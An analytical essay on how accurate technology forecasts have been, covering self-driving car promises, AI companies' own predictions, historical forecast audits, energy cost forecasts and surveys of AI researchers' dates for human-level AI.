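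Years can separate a new technology's first demonstration, its first service without human backup, and its wide use. In October 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of Google's self-driving cars. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public five years later, in a few suburbs, and such cars are still not in wide use.

| Promise | Made | Date given | Outcome | Duration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
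| Ford: driverless cars in volume for ride services | August 2016 | 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving affiliate in 2022 | None |
| Elon Musk: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | October 2016 | End of 2017 | Tesla missed the date | Above 1 |
| General Motors: driverless ride service in big cities | November 2017 | 2019 | Paid rides in San Francisco in June 2022 | 2.2 |
| Waymo: up to 20,000 new cars, enough for a million trips a day | March 2018 | About 2022 | About 57,000 trips a day in February 2026 | At least 1.7 |
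| Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis | April 2019 | 2020 | First rides with no employee in the car in January 2026 | 4 for the first such rides |

Waymo has grown substantially since 2020, however. In February 2026 the company reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and it had about 2,500 cars in late 2025. That is still only about 6% of the daily trips it had planned for 2022. Tesla started a much smaller service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat of each car.

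General Motors' subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, two and a half years later than promised. After a serious accident in October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. A forecaster scoring only launch dates would count the promise as late, but one who cared about wide use would count it as a failure.

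### Why the gap after the first demonstration was so long

Suppose a car needs human help once every 1,000 miles on average. It has a 98% chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration without help, but a fleet of such cars driving a million miles a week would need help about 1,000 times in that week. An impressive demonstration therefore provides very little evidence of how the car will handle situations that most drivers never meet.

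The accident that ended Cruise's service was one of these. Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Rare events can also affect a whole fleet at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and waited for confirmation from remote staff, who could not keep up with the requests.

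Proving that a driverless car is safe takes a long time, even if it already is. American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had the same rate r, the chance of seeing no deaths in n miles would be e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that its car's rate is lower, a company needs this chance to fall to 5%, so rn must be about 3, which means driving 275 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Companies can learn sooner from less serious crashes, which are much more common, but then they need a comparison with people driving on similar roads.

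Self-driving companies launched their first services sooner by choosing favourable areas, mapping them closely and keeping people available to help remotely. Each choice made the problem easier at first but left more work for later. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, argued in an October 2025 interview that self-driving was "nowhere near done". In his view, the companies had partly replaced the human driver in the car with people working out of passengers' sight.

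### What AI companies promised about their own systems

AI companies have started to predict how much of their own work AI will do by certain dates. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (by September 2025 at the latest) and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months (by March 2026).

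Amodei did not say clearly whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said the 90% figure had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, which is a narrower claim than most people had heard in March. "When AI builds itself" (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that the company's AI system, Claude, wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure looks lower than the one he gave in October, so he may have been counting code differently then.

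By the measure Anthropic published, the "essentially all" prediction appears to have missed even at Anthropic, which had strong reasons and ample opportunity to use AI. If the true share in May was still below 90%, the duration ratio for the six-month forecast was at least 14/6, or about 2.3. The prediction was presumably further off for code in general, since few other firms would have adopted AI as fast as Anthropic.

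The forecast was still closer to what happened than a prediction of little change would have been, because Claude's share grew from a few per cent to over 80% in about fifteen months. A ratio of 2.3 also means a much shorter delay here than it does for fusion, since it makes a six-month forecast wrong by eight months and a 22-year forecast wrong by almost three decades.

A separate problem is that the figure measures only how much code AI writes. A company can have AI write most of its code long before AI can do most of its engineering. Amodei himself said in March 2025 that programmers would still have to specify what a program was for and make the main design decisions.

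OpenAI appears to have met a target on time, with a ratio of actual to planned time of about 1. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but might fail to meet these goals. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in "Research acceleration" that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

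OpenAI set this goal, defined it and judged the result, so its claim is weaker evidence than a driverless taxi that anyone can hail. Help Net Security (September 2026), in "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI", reported that people had needed to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took the company's agents four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's definition, since human interns need help too, but it suggests that the system still needs supervision, like a self-driving car with a safety driver.

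Musk's claim about an AI smarter than any single human, which the review of 2025 predictions rated mostly false, brings the total to two apparent misses and one self-reported success. Three targets are too few for an average, and all of them cover two years or less, so they provide little evidence about whether AI companies' longer forecasts will slip as fusion's did.

### Whether self-driving is a good guide to AI in general

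Sceptics of early AI dates often point to self-driving cars. Driving is routine work that most adults learn, yet rich companies that spent many years and a great deal of money on automating it still took five years to get from one driverless ride to a small public service. The sceptics argue that jobs that need more judgement, such as science or management, should take longer. They think today's AI systems are at the stage Google's cars had reached in 2015, and that forecasters are again mistaking a good demonstration for a finished product.

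The usual reply is that a mistake on the road can kill someone within a second, so a car has to be extremely reliable to be useful without a driver. A programmer can test code and throw it away if it fails, so an AI system can save her time even if it often makes mistakes. Suppose a task takes her an hour, and an AI system gets it right 70% of the time. If checking the result takes ten minutes and she does the failed tasks herself, her average time falls to 28 minutes (10 + 0.3 × 60). Software also spreads faster, because a company can release it everywhere at once without building vehicles or preparing each city.

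This is a good reason to expect AI to be useful in some office work well before it is reliable. But the harm an undetected mistake can do matters more than the physical danger. Karpathy made this point in the same interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, when he compared driving with serious software, where one error can expose the private data of millions of people. He thought each further step in reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, took about as much work as the one before.

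Radiology shows that automation can also be slow in a job done largely at a screen. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Nine years later, hospitals were still employing and training them. A missed tumour, like a driving error, can do serious harm, and reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

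So the self-driving car record is a poor guide to when AI will help with work that people can check quickly, but a better one to when it will do work that nobody checks. OpenAI's next target, an automated researcher by March 2028, is probably closer to unchecked work, because checking whether a long research project was sound can take nearly as long as doing it.

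## Statistical audits of technology forecasts

Some researchers have audited technology forecasts by taking every checkable forecast from a list or set of documents, not only famous failures such as fusion, and finding out what happened to each. Success rates vary widely across the published audits, mostly because the audits define success differently. Few of them report whether the missed forecasts were too early or too late.

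### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the list after the century ended. Eight experts from industry and universities rated each item on a five-point scale running from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What?". About 45% earned an average rating of "Okay" or better. Satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers received high ratings, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives received low ones.

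Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than that, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether they meant something weaker than a 90–95% success rate, but points to their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They gave those odds as high as five to one, or 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were more likely still.

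The audit could not detect forecasts that were too late. Every item on the main list was supposed to exist by 2000, so an innovation that arrived in 1975 counted as a success, and the forecasts that failed were either too early or wrong altogether. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, partly fills that gap. He argues that someone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles would have expected far more than happened, and too little in only one large area, electronics. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* also accepts that technology forecasts are generally too optimistic, but names computers and wireless telephony as exceptions.

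The experts' ratings show a similar split. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because in 1967 its capabilities were already rising and its costs falling along steady trends.

### Military technology for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher success rate for 81 forecasts for 2020, made in the 1990s by five writers, one of them a novelist. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, with partial credit for forecasts that were half right. The average score was 0.76.

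Their standard was fairly easy to meet. A technology counted if someone had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale, or put it into even experimental use. Other choices made the test harder. The judges finished about two years before the forecasts were due, and the researchers had removed the forecasters' caveats, so a forecast that a weapon would be possible if research went well became a forecast that it would exist.

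This audit also can't identify forecasts that predicted a technology would arrive later than it did, because Kott and Perconti counted anything that arrived before 2020 as a success. They did not look for important technologies that nobody had predicted, and they regard this omission as a more profound limitation than the difficulty of interpreting old forecasts.

### Audits that recorded early and late misses

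*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter test. The event had to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, which means a duration ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years passed, compared with 14% of longer ones. Much of the gap between 14% and the Army judges' 76% probably comes from this rule. If someone in 1995 predicted a device for 2020 and it appeared in 2005, the Army judges would count the forecast as a success, but it would fail the 30% rule with a ratio of 0.4.

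Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the study used 310 verified forecasts and that a 2012 extension checked 1,055. In the extension, forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion.

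Mullins, one of the same researchers, later audited forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) drew on 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including United Nations population projections, NASA studies and *The Limits to Growth*. Her team found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess and could check 435 of them, including 128 about technology. Under the 30% rule, 35% of the checked forecasts succeeded, as did 37% of those about technology. Longer-range forecasts were no less successful this time, perhaps partly because the rule allows a 30-year forecast to miss by nine years and a ten-year forecast by only three.

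Mullins concludes that long-term forecasts are equally likely to be early or late. Weighting her average error for each forecasting method by the number of events shows that events arrived about a year sooner than forecast on average. Before calculating the averages, she removed 12 extreme misses, including nine events that came much earlier than forecast and three that came much later.

| Audit | Forecasts scored | What counted as correct | Share correct | Direction of the misses |
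|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% | Could only detect forecasts that were too early |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | A working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% | Could only detect forecasts that were too early |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | Within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond | Even |
| Mullins | 435 | Within 30% of the forecast period, or within the range given | 35% | Even, among events that happened |

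### Events that have not happened yet

An auditor can't measure how late an event is until it happens. Suppose forecasters expect each of ten machines to take ten years, and the machines actually take 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 25 and 30. After 12 years, four machines are finished, and they took nine years on average. An auditor who counts only those four reports a duration ratio of 0.9, which makes the forecast dates look slightly too late. But the median machine takes 15 years, so the median ratio is 1.5. If the auditor also recorded each unfinished machine as "more than 12 years", that group would include six of the ten machines, so the auditor would know that the median ratio is above 1.2.

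Mullins's figures on early and late misses cover only 236 of the 423 forecasts that remained after she removed the extreme misses. The other 187 have no arrival date. Some could never have one, such as a forecast of a growth rate that an economy failed to reach in the stated period, but others describe inventions that had not yet appeared.

The gap matters most for expert opinion, where nearly all the forecasts came from a 1964 report by the RAND Corporation. When the team checked the 58 expert forecasts, 19 had come true, on average 6.3 years sooner than predicted, and 39 had not. An event that experts in 1964 expected in 2000, and that still hadn't happened in 2018, had already taken 54 years instead of 36, so its ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 1.5. If most of those 39 events count as late arrivals, the typical expert forecast was too early, even though the forecasts that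 came true were too late on average. The even balance therefore holds only for events that happened, and the full set of forecasts probably tends to give dates that are too early. Fye and colleagues could also measure timing errors only for events that had happened, so their result presumably has the same weakness.

An audit can safely leave out forecasts that aren't due yet, as long as it leaves out all of them, including those whose predicted capability has already arrived. People who collect AI predictions can easily break this rule. If someone forecast a capability for 2030 and it arrived in 2025, anyone can already score the forecast as too late. If it instead arrives in 2040, the forecast was too early, but nobody can score it as a miss until after 2030. In 2026, a collection of scored AI forecasts for 2030 would therefore contain only the ones that were too late.

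### Vague forecasts and judges who know the outcome

The 1964 report predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* raises the question of whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else would count. The forecast doesn't settle this, so a judge has to decide, already knowing which machines people went on to build. Two honest judges can easily disagree, and Albright's eight experts differed greatly in how many of the 100 innovations they accepted.

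Vague wording can also make a forecast date look too late when it wasn't. Another item in the 1964 report expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The bazooka fits that description and dates from 1942, so the audit recorded the event as 42 years early. Mullins notes that her researchers suspected they had misread forecasts like this one. Five of her nine extreme early arrivals happened before the forecast was written. Removing them was reasonable, but less obvious misreadings may remain, since 41% of the verified forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation.

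The audits are also weak evidence that forecasting beats guessing. Mullins estimates that a random guess would pass the 30% rule 21% of the time, and concludes that every method does better. But she assumed that each method was at least as good as a guess and tested for evidence against that. Expert forecasts passed 17% of the time, less often than a guess would, and there were too few of them to rule out chance as the explanation. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the audit, does not find its random-guess baseline convincing.

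### Energy costs that fell faster than forecast

The strongest record of forecasts that were too late comes from the cost of energy technologies. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts made in various past years for six technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from panels of experts, and the researchers produced the others with two simple trend models.

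Under a generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year, while under Wright's law it falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If C₀ is the cost when producers have made X₀ units in total, the cost after X units is C₀(X/X₀)^(−w), where w measures how fast the industry learns. With w at 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

The trend models' central forecasts were closer to the 2019 costs than the experts' were, and their ranges included those costs more often. Both groups of forecasts underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. For 2030 costs, the experts tended to give narrower ranges than the models. This fits a wider pattern described in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021), in which real values fall outside experts' ranges too often.

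Models of the whole energy system erred in the same direction. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of them have overestimated the cost of renewable energy and underestimated how fast people would install it. Under Wright's law, underestimating installation can lead a forecaster to overestimate cost. If each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, a forecaster who expects three doublings in a decade will predict a 49% fall in costs. If there are seven doublings, costs will fall by 79%. Her forecast is wrong because she left out an accelerant, the growth in demand, even though she had the learning rate right.

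Solar power illustrates how large such errors can be when measured in time. Gambhir, an energy researcher quoted in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, says that experts risk being laughed out of the room if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, though solar costs have fallen by that much over a decade. That is about 15% a year. An expert who expected 5% a year would have predicted that the 80% fall would take 31 years, a duration ratio of 0.32. One who extended a trend of 10% a year would have predicted 15 years, a ratio of 0.65.

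However, cost forecasts don't predict how widely a technology will be used. The same article reports that the adoption of renewables lagged even as their costs fell below expert forecasts. This is compatible with what Way and colleagues found if people adopted renewables more slowly than the prices justified but faster than the models expected. Solar panels could therefore become cheap earlier than forecast even if a power system that runs mostly on them arrived late. Costs can also rise, as solar prices did slightly in early 2021 because polysilicon, a key material, had become much more expensive.

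Solar, like fusion, is a famous case, and choosing it for its success would be no better than choosing fusion for its failure. Meng and colleagues reduce that problem by scoring six energy technologies, but the six aren't independent cases. Meng and colleagues think the underestimates probably arose because widespread policies, together with social and market forces, changed the whole energy sector. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, they caution that they studied one period and a group of related technologies. Way and colleagues' forecasts of solar, wind and battery costs have a broader basis, since researchers had tested the method on past data from more than 50 technologies.

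### Modular products and one-off projects

Factories mass-produce solar panels and battery cells, so a manufacturer can try an improvement on the next batch and drop it if it fails. Engineers call such products modular. A nuclear power station takes years to build, its designers get few chances to apply lessons from the last one, and one late component can delay the whole project. One would expect forecasters to underestimate the progress of modular products, because small improvements compound, and to be too optimistic about one-off projects, where small problems add up.

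The cases described so far fit this distinction well, with solar power on one side and fusion on the other. But anyone who already knows how the cases turned out can find a property that separates them. Meng and colleagues drew the distinction in 2021, when the fall in solar costs was already well known, so they can't be credited with predicting it.

Costs in 2030 will provide a proper test. The trend models predict lower costs than the experts do for the more modular technologies and higher costs for the less modular ones. If the models turn out closer on both, modularity will have predicted the direction of the experts' errors. The existing results give one reason to doubt the role of modularity, because forecasters underestimated progress in almost all six technologies, and a sector-wide change in policy could explain that instead.

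A related distinction, between information technology and other technologies, has come closer to being tested. Albright noticed the distinction in 2002, after the outcomes were known. Kott and Perconti then looked for it in a different set of forecasts and found average scores of 0.87 for sensing, computing and communication and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. The probability of a gap that large by chance is between 0.4% and 3.5%, depending on how half-right forecasts are counted. The test is imperfect because Kott and Perconti had seen the scores for narrower categories before combining them into two groups. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why.

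These three results measure accuracy, so they don't show that forecasts about computing tend to be too late. Only Kay's remark about electronics and a few well-known examples suggest that they do. AI is also only partly modular. Companies train new models often and can copy a finished one at almost no cost, which makes the models more like solar panels, but the data centres and power supplies they need are large construction projects. A forecast of when a model will reach some test score could therefore be too late while a forecast of when its data centre will open is too early.

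## Surveys of AI researchers and the movement of expected dates

AI researchers have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. The earliest dates passed long ago, but nobody can score the later ones until a machine reaches human level or the dates pass. Until then, the best check on the forecasters is their record on narrower predictions that can already be scored.

### Early predictions that came due

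In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which gives a duration ratio of 3.9. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. They still couldn't in 2026, so that ratio is already above 3. The mathematician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that before the century ended people would probably build a machine far more intelligent than any human.

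These examples were picked because they are famous failures, so, like a list of opera houses that opened late, they can't show which way forecasts usually err. People outside the field also made mistakes in the other direction. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times in 1997 that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at the board game Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. That took 19 years, or 0.19 of the hundred years Hut had suggested.

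Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at a larger collection of AI predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, over a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also concluded that experts' dates looked no different from non-experts', but that comparison turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error.

*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, does find differences between groups in such a collection. People working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) gave dates around two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who in turn gave earlier dates than outsiders. AI Impacts suspects that people who already think AI is close are more likely to join the field, and that published predictions are therefore too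 early "by roughly decades".

That isn't the planning fallacy, because it would happen even if nobody misjudged their own project. It is also hard to prove, because specialists might give earlier dates simply because they know more, as AI Impacts concedes, and the groups were small, with only 13 statements since 2000 from AGI researchers and six from people outside AI and futurism. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that surveys may overrepresent optimists, but it cites AI Impacts for this, so the warning is not independent evidence.

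### Four surveys of published researchers

People who volunteer a prediction may be unusual even among AI researchers. In four surveys, AI Impacts has tried to avoid this bias by writing to everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Each time, it asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

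| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for the first three surveys come mostly from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports its results. The survey team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, some from people invited by mistake. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they can't reflect events in 2025 or 2026.

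Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 may not be any respondent's own estimate. Respondents disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations and found that a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, while another quarter gave it more than 60%.

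The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in late 2024. The expected date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT was released. AI Impacts had widened its sample from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the new venues gave answers similar to those of the other researchers, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change.

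The respondents' other answers changed much less. Their dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and the dates for 11 of those tasks moved later. This makes the 13-year shift in their date for machines mastering every task hard to explain. Perhaps the researchers learned something about the hardest tasks that the list didn't capture. They may also have become more excited about AI in general, which could affect forecasts of a distant, abstract goal more than forecasts of a concrete task such as folding laundry.

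It isn't clear which way the choice of respondents biases the date. The 2023 sample covered most of the field's recent authors, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports paying participants $50, which should have drawn in some who had no strong views. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were still only 69% as likely to respond as the average. By 2024 the leading AI companies were publishing less at these venues, so the sample probably had too few of their researchers. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the survey date is later than the whole field's would be. But optimists are more likely to go into AI, which makes the date earlier.

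### A forecast that assumes nothing goes wrong

Before giving a date for HLMI, respondents were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and to consider when HLMI would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Their answers are therefore conditional forecasts, like the fusion dates that depended on a budget, and a war that stopped research for twenty years would not refute them.

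A forecast of when HLMI will actually exist has to include the chance of major disruptions. Suppose a researcher gives a 55% chance of HLMI by 2050 if science continues normally, and a 20% chance that some disaster prevents it by then. Her overall chance is 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%, so her overall median date is after 2050. The instruction also doesn't define a major disruption, so one respondent might count a government ban on large AI projects, while another might treat it as ordinary politics.

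The survey question excluded some of the mishaps that make projects late, so their absence from the forecasts doesn't mean respondents failed to consider them. This is one reason to be cautious about applying a planning-fallacy correction to the survey dates. The forecasts still cover smaller setbacks, such as a failed method or a chip shortage.

### The same event with two dates

AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for HLMI, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job.

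Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume undisrupted science, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The averaged HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110. Respondents would have to believe there is a 38% chance that some disruption permanently prevents HLMI by then to lower that figure to about 50% (0.62 × 0.8 ≈ 0.5).

The order of the questions may have mattered more. Respondents in the occupations group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. AI Impacts then told them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. As in Tversky and Koehler's experiments on unpacking, respondents who have just pictured a job that is especially hard to automate may think it more probable that full automation will not have arrived by a given date.

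Asking for a year rather than a probability made a large difference to the forecasts. In 2023, half the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The others gave probabilities for dates 10, 20 and 40 years away, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The researchers had assigned people to the two versions at random, so the wording alone doubled the expected time to HLMI.

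They also asked a less direct question: how much of the distance to human-level performance had each respondent's area covered since they began working in it? If someone says 40% in ten years, the remaining 60% will take another 15 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years. However, 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, against 17% who said the first half, so for most of them this calculation leaves out an accelerant.

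Adamczewski combines the task and occupation answers into a single median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He finds that people cite the HLMI date far more often than the occupations date, which makes researchers' expectations look earlier and more settled than they are. He has moderate confidence in the pooling and very little in his choice of medians over averages. Even so, a forecaster who treats 2047 as the expert view is using a date 26 years earlier than the pooled median.

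Question wording matters less when comparing AI Impacts' surveys with each other, because the questions stayed nearly identical. The shift from 2060 to 2047 is therefore a real change in researchers' answers, regardless of what the correct date is.

### Milestones from the 2016 survey

In 2016 AI Impacts also asked researchers when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), Alexander compared the median dates with what had happened. He wrote that six forecasts had been too early and six too late, and judged the experts about right.

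Alexander counted a milestone as late if its date had passed and no AI had reached it, which avoids the error of scoring only events that have happened. His table doesn't quite match his total. It lists six milestones that AI reached sooner than forecast and eight that were late, including five that AI had still not reached.

A larger problem is that all six milestones that arrived early had forecast dates of 2026, and in mid-2023 such a milestone could count as early but not yet as late. Of the ten milestones due by then, two had arrived on time, eight were late and none had arrived early.

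| Median date given in 2016 | Milestones | Arrived early | On time | Late | Undecided in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to mid-2024 | 13 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 2026 | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2036 to 2066 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The forecasts for the second group had also come due by October 2026. Each of its 15 milestones had a median date of 2026, so if the forecasts were unbiased, seven or eight should have arrived by then. Six had arrived by the end of 2022, including transcribing speech as well as a person and writing simple Python programs. Computer speech that listeners can't tell from a recording has very probably arrived since, and convincing imitations of a pop star's songs arguably have. Those two would bring the total to eight even if AI had reached none of the other seven, so the forecasts for this group were either about right or too late.

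The most distant dates look much too late. The researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, where the top human score was 90. If that counts as matching the best entrants, the ratio is about 0.27. The researchers expected AI to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal in 2066. The person who made the January 2026 prediction about such a journal was already unsure that year whether AI had done so.

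The near dates tended to be too early and the far ones too late. Researchers with no general optimism or pessimism could produce this pattern if they were bad at judging which tasks were harder. When a ranking is mostly noise, the tasks ranked easiest will usually turn out harder than predicted, and those ranked hardest will turn out easier. Beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds had one of the earliest dates in 2016, but AI still hadn't done it in 2023. Adding ten years to every date would have improved the Angry Birds forecast but made the mathematics forecasts worse.

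Some of the late milestones may have been feasible on time. AI Impacts defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. DeepMind's StarCraft program had reached the game's top league by 2019, and the company then moved on to other projects. Few large laboratories have worked seriously on Angry Birds. Alexander could grade only what someone had done, which may make the forecasts look more premature than they were.

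### The same milestones six years later

AI Impacts put the same 32 milestones to researchers in the summer of 2022, and by Alexander's count nine arrived earlier than forecast and none late. None could have been late, because the earliest median date in that survey was 2024. The better evidence is that eight of the nine arrived when respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of having done so. If the 32 forecasts were well calibrated, at most about three milestones should arrive that early, whatever the date of the count.

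Those eight surprises are not independent. AI had already reached three of the nine milestones before the survey, which may have confused respondents, and ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, accounted for five of the others. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years, so their duration ratios are all below 0.1. The order in which respondents expected AI to reach the milestones also correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2.

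Alexander suggests that many respondents judge by how far away a task sounds, so they would give a fairly hard task about six years in both 2016 and 2022. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone's date moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept their dates fixed, and would have moved six years if they had always given the same wait. On this account, the 2016 researchers were partly lucky because the tasks they called a few years away really were, while the 2022 researchers gave similar waits for tasks that AI was about to accomplish.

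### Metaculus dates for general AI

Thousands of forecasters on Metaculus can change their answers at any time, so their dates show changes that surveys would miss. The site's question on "weakly general AI" requires one system to do well on the SAT and in a Turing test, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and explain its choices. A second question sets harder tests, including answering expert-level questions and assembling a scale model from instructions.

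As Alexander recounts, the expected date for the weaker system began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years and was still high in early 2021. In April 2022 it dropped sharply to around the end of the 2020s, where it remained in mid-2023. Commenters mostly attributed the drop to Google's PaLM, a language model whose performance suggested that larger systems would keep improving as earlier research had predicted. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which impressed the public far more, hardly moved the date.

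One forecaster defended the drop by saying that PaLM had removed uncertainty about a trend people already suspected. Another thought the community had been "wildly out of line with progress in the field" before the drop. Neither view explains why the date had risen by 15 years in between, and Alexander thinks there was almost no reason for the rise.

The expected date for weakly general AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the harder question.

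An expected date can move later without anyone becoming more pessimistic. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening in any given year. The chance that it won't happen within three years is 0.8³, or 51%, so her median is about three years away. If a year passes without the event, her median is still about three years away, so the date has moved a year later. The Metaculus question also requires someone to run a single system through all the tests. In the first half of 2023, one experienced user said he worried more about whether anyone would do this than about whether an AI could pass.

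### From a changed date to an error

The move from 2060 to 2047 is evidence of a 13-year error only if 2047 is right. The shortening dates therefore don't by themselves show that AI forecasters are biased towards dates that are too late, though people often infer this. Alexander states the condition when he writes that the Metaculus date of three years earlier was 25 years off "if we believe today's estimate".

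A reasonable forecast can later need a large revision. A researcher in 2022 might think there is a 40% chance that scaling up current methods will be enough for HLMI. She expects HLMI around 2040 if it is and around 2070 if it isn't, so her median is close to 2070. If she becomes convinced a year later that scaling is enough, her median moves about 30 years earlier, even though 40% may have been a fair reading of the evidence in 2022.

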